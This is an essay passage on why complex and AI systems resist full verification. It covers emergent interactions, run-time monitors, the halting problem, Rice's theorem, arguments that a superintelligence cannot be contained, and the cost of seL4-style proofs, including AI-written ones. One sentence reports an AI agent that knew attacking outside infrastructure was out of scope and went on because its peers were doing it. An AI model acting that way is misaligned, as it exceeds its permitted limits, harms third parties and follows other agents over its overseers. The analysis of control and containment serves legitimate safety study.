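Tests of pairs miss faults that appear only when three or more conditions combine. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) cite a study of an AI program that planned spacecraft operations, in which testing all pairs of input values caught over 80% of some types of bug but only about half of others. NIST recommends testing combinations of four to six conditions for strong assurance. In several studies, such tests found every fault that exhaustive testing did, although NIST does not guarantee that they always will.

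The method needs a list of conditions, which a language model's prompt doesn't have. Testers who treated each of 100 token positions as a condition with 50,000 possible values would need at least 50,000², or 2.5 billion, tests to cover every pair. Few sentences depend on only two of their tokens anyway. NIST's finding also concerns a program's inputs, not how many components are running, so it gives little reassurance about failures like the routers'.

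### What the engineering remedies leave uncovered

The simplest remedy is to remove unneeded functions. Engineers often buy a ready-made component for a few of its functions, and the unused ones can still cause problems. They can wrap the component in a layer of software that passes on only the requests they want, or use partial evaluation, in which a tool fixes some of the component's options in advance and removes code that can no longer run. Neither method prevents conflicts between functions that people want, such as Alice's screening and Bob's forwarding.

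Strict partitioning gives each program its own memory and a limited share of the processor. This prevents programs from interacting in ways nobody intended, as when one overwrites another's memory or takes all the processor's time. Rushby thinks strong partitioning can eliminate these hazards, but it does not block interactions through the physical machine. He gives the example of Concorde's tyres and fuel tanks. In the crash of 2000, a piece of a burst tyre hit the wing, a tank ruptured and the fuel caught fire. Kopetz and colleagues use the term "hidden channels" for flows of information that the sender and the designers don't know about. For instance, attackers can exploit electromagnetic emissions from a smart card's processor.

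Partitioning cannot block a connection that the system needs. *Complex* (Nolan, 2019) describes two programs that set the price of a rare book on the genetics of flies. One priced the book 2% below its competitor. The other had no copy in stock, so it charged 27% more than the market price to cover buying one and reselling it at a profit. Each daily round multiplied the price by 0.98 × 1.27, or about 1.24. At that rate, a book that starts at $50 passes $23 million in about 60 days, and the real price did rise above $23 million. Each program followed its rule, which required it to read the other's price.

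In run-time monitoring, a separate component checks the system while it works and intervenes if a measurement leaves its expected range. A price ceiling is a simple example. Kopetz and colleagues recommend that the monitor check only the system's state, because also following the processes behind each change of state would make it much more complicated. They apply the idea to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. Although investigators could not reconstruct exactly what happened, Kopetz and colleagues think that a monitor with no knowledge of the trading algorithms could have prevented the crash by stopping trading in less than a millisecond.

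Monitoring can catch problems whose causes nobody foresaw. But someone has to decide in advance what to measure, so a monitor will miss a type of harm that nobody thought to measure. The system also needs a safe state to return to. This is easier to provide for an exchange, which can suspend trading, than for an aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air.

In hazard analysis, engineers work systematically through a design and ask what could go wrong, such as a braking command arriving late. Rushby describes this as trying to think of everything, and acknowledges that nobody can be sure of having done so. He mentions a proposal to rate engineers' ignorance of each component as low, medium or high, work out how this affects the whole system, and replace the worst components with better-understood ones. This helps with gaps that engineers know about. Kopetz and colleagues accept that even a thorough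 design analysis cannot uncover every mechanism that might cause trouble in a large system of systems.

Engineers can find some of the remaining interactions by experiment. In chaos testing, they slow down or disrupt a component and see what else this affects. Nolan considers this easier and far more reliable than trying to model every possible interaction, though it only reveals the effects of disturbances that someone chose to try.

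### Whether to contain interactions or make use of them

Partitioning is related to an older idea about why people can understand complex systems. Herbert Simon described many systems as nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. His example was a building where heat spreads through each room in hours but between rooms in days. Anyone predicting how the temperature within one room will even out over an afternoon can ignore the other rooms. *From Modularity to Emergence* (Chen and Crilly, 2016) describes modular design similarly, as a way to contain complexity within well-defined boundaries.

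Dividing a system into modules can reduce the checking required. If engineers divide 20 components into four modules of five, and the modules interact only as wholes, there are 40 pairs to check inside the modules and 6 between them, instead of 190. But weak interactions can add up. In the router simulations, processing another router's message delayed the timer by 0.11 seconds in a cycle of about two minutes, which is less than a thousandth of the cycle. Someone who ignored the delay would have predicted the next few cycles quite accurately but missed the synchronisation that followed.

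The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that have both interactive complexity, where failures can interact in ways nobody expects, and tight coupling, where one event follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Kopetz and colleagues describe a case with both features, although they do not use it to support Perrow. A fault in an industrial plant sets off many alarms at once, and the messages slow the network. The communication software resends any message that isn't acknowledged in time, which slows the network further, until it collapses just when the operators need it most.

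Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, while tolerating and improving less dangerous systems such as air travel. Rushby considers his own diagnosis very similar to Perrow's, but he mentions some evidence against too much pessimism. The amount of safety-critical software in aircraft and spacecraft doubles every two years, but the accident rate does not. This suggests engineers can manage growing complexity, at least in an industry that is very careful about safety.

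Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, agrees with Perrow that reliable components do not guarantee a safe system, but not that accidents are inevitable. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which the software mistook for contact with the ground, so it shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked as specified. Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system. She recommends that engineers start from the accidents they want to prevent, work out what each part must never do, and ensure that something or someone enforces each constraint. Her method needs a list of unacceptable outcomes, which is far shorter than a complete specification but could still be incomplete.

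In *Emergent Engineering*, David Krakauer (2019) recommends working with components' ability to adapt rather than limiting it. Krakauer says classical engineers limit adaptation and use components that are as close to faultless as possible to try to prevent unexpected emergent behaviour. This approach helped people reach the Moon, but he argues that it has done much less for economies and the treatment of cancer, because the parts of those systems adapt whether engineers want them to or not. For such systems, he recommends changing the incentives of the parts, accepting that many of them will make errors, and aiming for a good range of outcomes instead of a single best one.

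Krakauer's examples include vaccines, which only provoke the immune system, while the immune system provides nearly all the protection. He also mentions auctions, which draw on what buyers and sellers know, and brain implants, which work because the brain learns to use them. These are good examples of people using systems they could not have specified, but weaker evidence for building a new adaptive system, because immune systems, markets and brains already existed and people had long experience of them. His tolerance of error also suits some problems better than others. A vaccine can be very useful even if it fails in one person out of twenty, but that failure rate would be unacceptable in a reactor's emergency shutdown system.

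These writers disagree more about how to deal with possible surprises from large systems than about whether surprises will happen. Perrow would abandon a system if its worst possible accident was bad enough, whereas Leveson would build it with stronger constraints. Krakauer recognises the value of classical engineering, and Rushby thinks designers should reduce emergence in some cases and embrace it in others.

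The sharpest conflict is over how much freedom to give the parts. Krakauer wants to use their ability to adapt. Rushby also sees advantages in more autonomous components, but warns that intelligent ones can frustrate the whole system's goals. His example is the pilots' actions on Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Adaptation can help a system cope with events its designers did not foresee, but it also makes the parts' behaviour harder to specify.

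## What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even if the owner of an email agent managed to write a complete specification, she would still need to know whether the agent meets it. Mathematicians have known since the middle of the twentieth century that nobody can write a program that checks every agent against every specification. This result doesn't rule out proving that an advanced AI system is safe, though some writers on AI conclude that it does.

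### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program could check the odd numbers in order and stop at the first one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as the even number 6 does (1 + 2 + 3). Mathematicians have searched for centuries without finding such an odd number or proving that none exists, so nobody knows whether the program would ever stop, and running it would settle the question only if it did.

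The halting problem is to write a program that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether that program will stop on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible. If such a program existed, called Halts, someone could use it to write another, called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program and runs Halts to determine whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If Halts outputs yes, Contrary loops forever, and if Halts outputs no, Contrary stops. So when Contrary receives its own text, it loops if Halts outputs that it will stop, and stops if Halts outputs that it will loop. Halts is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

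### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to nearly every question about what programs do. His theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. Never outputting a password is one such property. The theorem doesn't cover having fewer than 100 lines, which depends on the program's text and can be checked by counting. Rice proved that for any property the theorem covers, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether the program has it.

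The proof shows that a checker for any of these properties would solve the halting problem:

1. Call the property P, and suppose that a checker decides it for every program.
2. Let Silent be a program that runs forever on every input. Assume that Silent lacks P. (If it has P, use the property of lacking P instead, which the same checker can decide.)
3. Some program must have P. Call it Good.
4. Take any program M and any input w. Write a new program, Test, which first runs M on w and ignores the result, then runs Good on whatever input Test received.
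5. If M stops on w, Test behaves exactly like Good, so it has P. If M never stops on w, Test never reaches Good and behaves like Silent, so it lacks P.
6. The checker's verdict on Test therefore reveals whether M stops on w. No procedure can do that for every M and w, so the checker cannot exist.

### How writers on AI have used these theorems

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this kind of proof to a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any person. They imagine a controller that blocks any program that would harm humans and lets all others run. To show that nobody can write one, they describe a program that runs another program, M, on an input, w, and then calls HarmHumans, a routine that harms humans. This program harms people only if M stops, so a perfect controller would solve the halting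 problem.

The impossibility result applies to a controller that must stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A controller that blocked everything would contain a superintelligence, but it would be useless. A more practical one would run only programs that came with a proof of harmlessness. It would also block some harmless programs, but the result does not rule it out.

Alfonseca and colleagues reject restricting the class of programs because they expect a superintelligence to be able to run any program and to take the state of the world as its input. This objection is serious for a machine that runs whatever code it receives, as an agent with a command line may, because its designers have no general way to tell what the code will do. But they can still limit what the code can reach. If an email agent can access the mail server only through commands to read and send, it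 can't delete a message, whatever code it runs, unless the server has a fault.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has drawn especially broad conclusions from results like these. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) credits him with introducing the term "unverifiability" in 2017 for the impossibility of fully verifying proofs, software and the behaviour of intelligent agents. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) also cites his work on whether people can control and monitor AI, and a law-journal article by Brennan that applies the same reasoning to compliance with ethical rules. Rice's theorem supports such claims about a single procedure for all AI systems, but not about each system individually.

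*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) goes further and describes artificial agents as "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them". This is wrong as a general statement. For example, a program can predict the state of the blinking row of three cells in the Game of Life without working through the steps.

### Why a designer can escape Rice's theorem

A general checker would have to work on every program, but a designer needs a proof for only one program and can choose which. If a programmer has written two sorting programs and can prove only one correct, she can use that one.

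People can sometimes work out what a difficult program will do, too. Alfonseca and colleagues use Turing machines, which are very simple theoretical computers, to show how hard prediction is. They report that researchers believed about 40 of the machines with five working states would run forever but had not proved it. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining case with a computer-checked proof. There is still no single method that works for all Turing machines, regardless of how many states they have.

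Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from components that provably have the desired property, and combining them only in ways that provably preserve it. This gives infinitely many systems with proofs, so designers can avoid the many others that have no proof either way. The proposal doesn't help much with existing trained models, because training doesn't produce a proof about their parameters. But these models do have the advantage of being finite.

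### What changes when the machine is finite

Turing's programs can use unlimited memory and run forever. A neural network that processes one input does a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops. If the input is L bits long, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs. Melo and colleagues point out that a program could run the network on every one and check the outputs. The question is therefore decidable, meaning some procedure is certain to answer it eventually. But a network that reads five 32-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, possible inputs. Checking them all at a billion per second would take more than 10³¹ years.

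Melo and colleagues also suggest a less demanding way to guarantee that a system meets its specification. A second program checks each output as the network produces it and replaces any unacceptable one with a safe default. The combined system always meets the specification, provided that the network and the checker always finish running. The hard part, as they acknowledge, is writing the checker, which would have to recognise every unacceptable email.

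The guarantee also covers only one output at a time. An agent runs a model in a loop until it reaches its goal, which might never happen, so Melo and colleagues recommend a counter that ends the run after a set number of steps. They argue that once a system is certain to stop, its other properties become decidable too. This is true only if its inputs are also limited. For example, a program that checks whether an odd number equals the sum of its smaller divisors will always stop, but whether it would ever report "yes" is the same unsolved problem as before.

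Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a procedure can check any one fixed, finite system, but objects that a self-modifying AI might become any of infinitely many systems. He cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it holds in all finite structures. He also applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. If programs rewrite themselves by a rule that can turn a safe program into an unsafe one, then under some technical conditions no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its next rewrite will leave its safety unchanged. He concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

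That conclusion is too strong, because designers can choose the rewriting rule as well as the program. Suppose a spam filter recalculates its table of word probabilities every night. Its behaviour keeps changing, but it will provably never delete a message if the code around the table can only move messages to the inbox or the junk folder and the nightly update cannot alter that code. Gumbau Mezquita would regard this restriction as a sacrifice of generality, and it is, but many owners would gladly accept it.

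### Why checking a neural network can take so long

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that, for one common type of network, even a method that avoids trying every input is unlikely to be fast in every case. These networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, x), leaving positive numbers unchanged and turning negative ones into zero. The method must decide whether any input within certain limits produces an output within certain limits, such as a range that the specification forbids.

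Katz and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed answer by running the network on it. But a method that solved every case quickly would also make it possible to quickly solve a large family of other problems that have no known fast solution, and most computer scientists doubt such a method exists.

The proof turns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which is already known to be NP-complete, into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", and the challenge is to make all of them true at once by choosing which letters are true. If 1 means true and 0 means false, "not c" is 1 − c, and a network can compute the clause as

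y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

This gives 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, so its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. Katz and colleagues add further ReLUs to handle inputs between 0 and 1. A fast way to check whether any such network can reach a given output would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

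The obvious method splits each ReLU into two cases, depending on whether its input is positive. With 300 ReLUs, there could be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and networks trained on real data may be much easier than networks built to encode puzzles. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of 300-ReLU networks from a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions.

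The theoretical results are worse for transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) shows that a similar problem is undecidable for the idealised transformers that theorists usually study. The problem becomes decidable if the transformer uses fixed-size numbers, as real computers do, but solving it can still be extremely slow. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) analyses how hard it is to tell whether a fixed-precision transformer accepts at least one input, of any length. Under standard assumptions, the time this takes in the worst case is an exponential of an exponential of the transformer's size.

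A small transformer can count up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, where N grows with the transformer's size, and the shortest input it accepts may be about that long. For N = 10, this is about 10³⁰⁸ symbols. A deployed language model reads a limited number of tokens, so its developer can ignore inputs of that length, but there are still far too many shorter inputs to test.

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses results like these to argue against any general procedure for certifying AI in open-ended use. He cautions that these results describe the worst case and do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify.

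### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) argues that verification has limits that no amount of computing power can remove. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity.

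Hasan treats each use of an AI system as a string x that contains the input, the output and the policy the output must follow. P(x) means that the output complies, and K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x. He assumes that the verifier proves only true statements, and that at least a fixed fraction of strings comply at infinitely many lengths. The second assumption implies that some compliant strings are very complex. He then proves that for large enough n, the verifier cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n".

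Suppose a formal system could prove that some specific string x can only be printed by programs longer than n = 1,000,000 bits. A program could search through all possible proofs until it found one like this, then print the x it mentions. This program would have to contain the proof verifier, which might take 10,000 bits, and the number n, which takes about 20 more. So a program of roughly 10,020 bits would print a string that supposedly needs more than a million, which is a contradiction.

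Hasan infers from this that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a given complexity. But his proof only rules out proving P(x) and K(x) > n together. The difficulty comes from K(x) > n, which Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 to be unprovable for large n. P(x) alone may be easy to prove. Suppose the policy is that every reply must begin with "Hello". A fixed fraction of random strings would comply, as Hasan assumes, and the verifier would need to read only the first five letters, however complex the rest of the reply was.

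Some policies would defeat any fixed verifier, such as a requirement that the reply contain a program that never stops. This is because of the halting problem, not the complexity of the reply. Hasan recommends that each output come with a proof of compliance. This is a reasonable design, and it relies on compliance being provable for individual outputs.

### Computational irreducibility

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram argued that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can predict their behaviour faster than running them. His premise is that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple can perform computations as sophisticated as any other system's. If so, no one can build a predictor that reliably works faster than such a system itself runs. Computational irreducibility is close to Bedau's weak emergence.

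One of Wolfram's examples is Rule 30, which acts on a row of black and white cells. At each step, a cell takes its left neighbour's colour if the cell and its right neighbour are both white, and the opposite of its left neighbour's colour otherwise. Starting from a single black cell, this produces a middle column that looks random. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether there is a shortcut for computing the column's later entries, so even in this simple case he was relying on observation rather than proof.

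Theorems by Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel show that an expressive system can behave unpredictably, but not that it always will. A general-purpose computer can run any program, yet it is predictable when it runs a calculator. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* therefore overstates the theorems when it claims they prove that any AI expressive enough for general intelligence will behave in irreducible and unpredictable ways.

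People can prove things about Rule 30 without predicting its details, just as they can prove that the Game of Life board never has more than 10,000 living cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its immediate neighbours, so a pattern that starts from one black cell can be at most 2t + 1 cells wide after t steps. Similarly, someone might prove that an AI system will never take a certain action, even if they can't predict what it will do instead.

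### Whether the necessary mathematics exists

In *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2021) argue that people cannot design an intelligent machine. Such a machine, they say, would have to cope with complex systems, such as street traffic and conversations, where new elements and variables keep appearing, behaviour depends on context, and no stable statistical pattern holds over time. A mathematical model needs a fixed set of variables, and a model that learns from data also needs representative samples. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that machines cannot learn to conduct real conversations, because past conversations never fully represent future ones. They believe that existing mathematics cannot produce even the intelligence of an insect.

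ChatGPT appeared a year later, and people now have long conversations with language models on subjects that nobody selected in advance. The models still make mistakes that no person would, as Landgrebe and Smith predicted, but they plainly meet many of people's expectations of a conversation. Landgrebe and Smith also wrote that trained models do not generalise and will always be restricted to narrow tasks. Großmann quotes an agent from the 2026 Hugging Face incident that recognised that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope and continued because its peers were doing it. This behaviour is alarming, but it does not fit the description of a system restricted to narrow tasks. Another of Landgrebe and Smith's examples was a self-driving car in downtown San Francisco, where Waymo has sold driverless rides since 2023.

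Landgrebe and Smith mistakenly assumed that a model trained on unrepresentative data must fail. They note that weather forecasts are never accurate over longer periods, yet people use them every day. Other parts of their argument have held up better. Nobody has written down a mathematical model of conversation, and developers of language models succeeded by training on examples instead. Landgrebe and Smith are also right that no training set can represent every future situation, though this is a bigger problem for someone who wants a guarantee than for someone who wants a useful product.

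### What is impossible, expensive or untouched

Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved that nobody can write:

- a procedure that decides for every program and input whether the program will stop;
- a procedure that decides for every program whether it has a given behavioural property, if some programs have the property and others lack it;
- a controller that can handle any program, blocking all the harmful ones and none of the harmless ones.

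Some tasks are possible in principle but may be far too expensive:

- checking a finite network on every input up to a fixed length;
- deciding whether a ReLU network can produce a forbidden output, which is NP-complete;
- deciding whether a fixed-precision transformer accepts any input at all, when there is no limit on the input's length.

The theorems leave open whether people can:

- build a useful AI system from components chosen because they are provable;
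- limit a system's actions without predicting its behaviour;
- write a complete specification for a complex AI system in the first place.

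## The cost of software proved to meet a specification

seL4, an operating-system kernel, is one of the best-known programs designed to be proved correct. A kernel has full control of a computer, including which programs may use which memory and devices. seL4 is a microkernel, so it does only what other programs could not safely do themselves, such as switching between programs and passing messages. A team at the Australian research institute NICTA completed the first proof of its correctness in 2009 and kept unusually good records of the work involved.

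### What the seL4 team proved

The team wrote an abstract specification of what every kernel operation should do, and proved that the C code never does anything the specification forbids. A specification like this can leave choices open. For example, it might require only that the kernel run some ready program, while the C code has a particular rule for choosing one.

For the proof, the team defined a relation R between the states of the C program and the states of the specification. They showed that if R(s, σ) holds and the C code can move from s to s′, then the specification allows a move from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds. Because this is true of every step, the code stays within the specification however long it runs. The team wrote the proof in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks each step.

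If the proof's assumptions hold, seL4 cannot crash or loop forever while handling a request, no matter what the programs running on it do. The team later proved that programs cannot change or read data without permission.

The proof depends on substantial assumptions. According to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the original proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. It left out the start-up code and 600 lines of assembly code, and it assumed that the compiler and hardware were correct. The team has since proved that the machine code matches the C, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, reports that their model of the machine still omits its caches and start-up. The model also does not represent time, so a program might still leak a secret through how long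 its operations take.

Even so, a small verified kernel can protect a much larger system. Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, has flown tests with seL4 running on its mission computer. Klein and colleagues report that professional attackers, given full control of an unverified Linux system on that computer, could not break out of it to harm the rest of the system. The same attackers had succeeded against earlier versions of the project's test vehicles.

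### The cost per line

Trustworthy Systems puts the whole project at about 25 person-years, including 200,000 lines of proof that people wrote by hand. About 20 of those person-years went into the proof. With 220 working days in a year, that comes to

20 × 220 / 8,700 ≈ 0.5 person-days per line of C,

and each line of C needed 23 lines of proof. Nearly half of the proof effort went into tools and libraries that the team could use again. They think they could repeat the whole project in under 10 person-years, or about a quarter of a day per line, but nobody has measured this.

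Dollar figures are less reliable. NICTA (2009) put the total at $6 million, or about $690 a line, while the team later gave $362 a line for nearly the same work. Most of the difference comes from the cost of a person-year, which was $240,000 in the first calculation and roughly $140,000 in the second.

Other verified programs have been cheaper per line. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, a report by a company that develops AI for software verification, includes a survey of large projects published between 2008 and 2022. The median project verified 2,558 lines of code per person-year, about six times seL4's rate. Estimates for a million-line system therefore vary widely:

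| Rule | Person-years for a million lines |
|---|---|
| seL4's rate for the proof, tools included (20 person-years for 8,700 lines) | 2,300 |
| The team's estimate for repeating seL4, design and coding included (10 person-years for 8,700 lines) | 1,150 |
| The median rate in Theorem Labs' survey (2,558 lines per person-year) | 390 |
| seL4's 20 person-years, growing with the square of the code's length | 264,000 |

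At $140,000 per person-year, the first rule gives about $320 million and the last about $37 billion.

### Why multiplication misleads

The first three rules assume that a program twice as long takes twice as much work to verify, but Klein and colleagues found signs that the work grows faster. In seL4, longer code had proportionally longer specifications, and longer proofs took proportionally more effort. But when the statement of a lemma (an intermediate result) involved twice as many definitions, its proof was typically about four times as long. Together, these findings suggest that effort grows with the square of the code's length. A million lines is 115 times seL4's length, so the last rule multiplies the effort by 115², or about 13,200.

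This is probably because much of the seL4 proof concerns invariants, facts that must be true before and after every operation. One invariant is that a reference to a thread points to an actual thread. The team proved more than 150 invariants, and every operation has to preserve all of them. A program with twice as many operations and twice as many invariants has four times as many combinations to prove.

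The evidence for a quadratic relationship is thin, though. Klein and colleagues measured individual lemmas, not whole specifications, and the pattern was clear only after they discounted definitions that a lemma's proof never used. A later study of about 200 other collections of Isabelle proofs found a good fit in only about 50, although software verification was well represented among those. Extrapolating from seL4 to a million lines also goes a hundred times beyond the data.

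*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on computer security, applies the same rule to the Linux kernel. Linux has about 40 million lines, 4,000 times as many as seL4's roughly 10,000. Starting from an optimistic 8 person-years for seL4, the rule gives 4,000² × 8, or 128 million person-years. No one would attempt this, nor would anyone build a verified system of that size this way. If a million lines could be divided into 115 programs of seL4's length that interacted only in simple ways, the work would take closer to the 2,300 person-years in the table. The effort needed for a large verified system therefore depends heavily on how well its designers can separate its parts.

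Multiplication also doesn't account for the order of the work. Once the team had proved that seL4's code met its specification, they could prove further properties from the specification alone. Proving that programs cannot change data without permission took only 7.4 person-months.

The effort needed to verify later changes varies widely. One new operation, which bundled several existing ones, took a day to design and write and about a week to verify. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, 17% of the original proof effort, because it broke facts that other parts of the proof relied on. Developers who update their product every week would have to do this verification work repeatedly.

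### Ordinary software and certified software

Klein and colleagues estimate that verifying seL4 made it about five times as expensive as good ordinary engineering. *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post by the seL4 team, puts seL4's cost, excluding tools, at two to three times that of Pistachio, a similar kernel that an experienced university team had built without a proof. Compared with much commercial firmware, which costs only $20 to $40 a line, the ratio would be ten or more.

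seL4's cost compares more favourably with that of certified software. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products, a rule of thumb puts the cost of the second-highest level at $1,000 per line of code. Trustworthy Systems calculates that developing seL4 this way would have cost $8.7 million and given less assurance. (NICTA's 2009 figure of $87 million rests on a misprint that the team later corrected.) But Heiser (2021) explains in *Verification and seL4* that the rule covers design, implementation, evaluation and certification. The $6 million for seL4 did not include certification, so a maker who needed a certificate as well as a proof would have to pay more.

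Verified software can also run more slowly. Passing a message took 227 processor cycles in the verified version of seL4, compared with 188 in the team's fastest unverified version. CompCert is a compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces does what the original C program specifies. According to the cyber-resilience essay, that proof took 6 person-years, but programs compiled with CompCert can run more slowly because nobody has verified some of the optimisations that other compilers use. The version of seL4 for several processor cores remains unverified, according to the same essay.

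### The claim that proof could cost nothing extra

The 2016 post predicted that verified software would soon cost no more than ordinary software. It based this prediction on Cogent, a programming language whose design prevents many memory-use errors. A tool translates a Cogent program into C and generates a proof that the translation is correct. People then only have to prove that the Cogent program meets its specification. For seL4, the team had done the equivalent of both steps by hand.

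They tested the approach on two operations of a file system, with 500 lines of Cogent and 7,500 lines of proof. This took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. According to the post, little should be concluded from such small pieces of code, because effort grows roughly with the square of size. The file system was also easier to divide into modules than a kernel. The Cogent version stored and retrieved data as fast as one in ordinary C but used about twice as much processor time.

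The post's author expected the remaining gap to close within a few years. Nine years later, Kleppmann (2025) wrote in *Prediction* that formal verification was still uncommon in industry. He thinks this is because, for most systems, bugs are expected to cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. At $362 a line, a verified program of 10,000 lines costs about $3.6 million, which might be reasonable for an aircraft but not for a spam filter. Kleppmann adds that the cost of a program's bugs often falls on its users rather than its developers.

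### Proofs written by AI

Kleppmann expects AI to reduce the cost of proving that software meets its specification. Language models sometimes produce nonsense, but this does little harm in a proof, because the proof assistant rejects any invalid step and the model can try again. In December 2025, he thought a specialist still had to guide the work, but that full automation might come within a few years.

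Two months later, Theorem Labs reported using AI models to translate all 1,276 statements in a textbook on program verification from Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, to another called Lean. The models also had to prove that each translation was equivalent to the original. They completed 97% without help. People then spent about 15 hours on six very difficult statements that were holding up the rest, and the models finished the job. The company estimates that people would have needed 2.75 person-years, and claims a speed-up of more than 350 times on the proofs alone.

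That speed-up is a company's comparison with its own estimate. The company says it applied the median rate of 2,558 lines per person-year to 215,000 lines of proof, but this would give 84 person-years, not the 2.5 it reports for the proofs. Its figure better fits the roughly 6,000 lines of the original statements. The 15 hours cover only the six hard statements, not the building of the system that set and checked the tasks. There is no price for the computing, although the models wrote about 7 million lines of proof in the process.

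Modularity mattered here too. When a model had to translate a statement along with all its dependencies, it never succeeded if there were more than nine. The researchers therefore let it take earlier results as given and prove only the new part.

The textbook is not production software. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) still used a theorem from seL4 to show why language models struggle with real systems. But in July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) reported complete success on a demanding body of proofs. The academic researchers tested Claude Code, an AI programming agent, with the model Claude Opus 4.7 on Iris, a library for reasoning about programs in which several processes share memory.

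The agent received one lemma at a time. It read the surrounding files and wrote a proof, which a separate program passed to Coq. If Coq rejected the proof, the agent received the failing step and the error message and tried again, up to thirty times. The program also blocked commands that skip a proof and checked that the agent had not dropped or altered the lemma. Without expert intervention, the agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's core and 217 about the standard libraries of the programming language Rust. Earlier AI systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in their tests, most of which were easier.

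Kan and colleagues write that a difficult Iris lemma can take an expert hours or even days. At an average of only one hour each, all 4,257 lemmas would take one person nearly two and a half years. But people had already written Iris's definitions and chosen its lemmas over more than a decade. A team starting a new proof has to work out which lemmas and invariants it needs. Establishing invariants took 80% of the effort in the larger of seL4's two proof stages. The existing Iris proofs are also public, so the model may have been trained on many of them.

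The cost of AI-written proofs is harder to establish than their success rate. A useful measure would be the computing cost of writing the proof divided by that of writing the program. The seL4 team spent about nine times as much labour on proof as on designing and writing the kernel, but few research groups publish the corresponding ratio for AI. The available results show that some proofs now need much less human labour, but they do not yet establish what a verified product would cost.

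Faster proofs also do not remove the problem of size. The cyber-resilience essay describes a speed-up of 3 to 10 times as most plausible over the next few years. Under its rule that effort grows with the square of a program's length, verifying 100,000 lines would take 200 person-years even with a tenfold speed-up, and verifying a million lines would take 2,000 person-years even with a hundredfold one. The results from Iris make the forecast speed-up look low for proving lemmas that people have already stated, but they do not test the rule on large programs.

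Another obstacle is that engineers often cannot combine a proof about one component with a proof about another. Galois' article *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* attributes this to the dozens of incompatible mathematical descriptions that researchers have written of the things such proofs rely on, including the C language, computer memory and processes that run at the same time. Galois does verification work, and the shared foundations it wants the field to agree on would create more work for companies like it, but the difficulty is real for anyone who wants to verify a whole system.

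### The cost of deciding what to prove

The specification was a small part of the work on seL4. The team spent about 4 person-months on the abstract specification, 26 on designing and writing the kernel, and 240 on proofs and tools. If AI had cut the work on proofs and tools a hundredfold, that work would have taken 2.4 person-months, less than the specification. The whole project would still have taken about 32 person-months, roughly an eighth of the original 270.

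Writing the specification was quick partly because the team already knew what a kernel should do. Even so, NICTA reports about 150 errors in the specification, 150 in the design and 160 in the C code. The team found many of these when it tried to prove that two descriptions of the kernel agreed. This check is weaker if the same AI model writes the code and the specification, because a single misunderstanding can end up in both, and the proof will then succeed despite the error.

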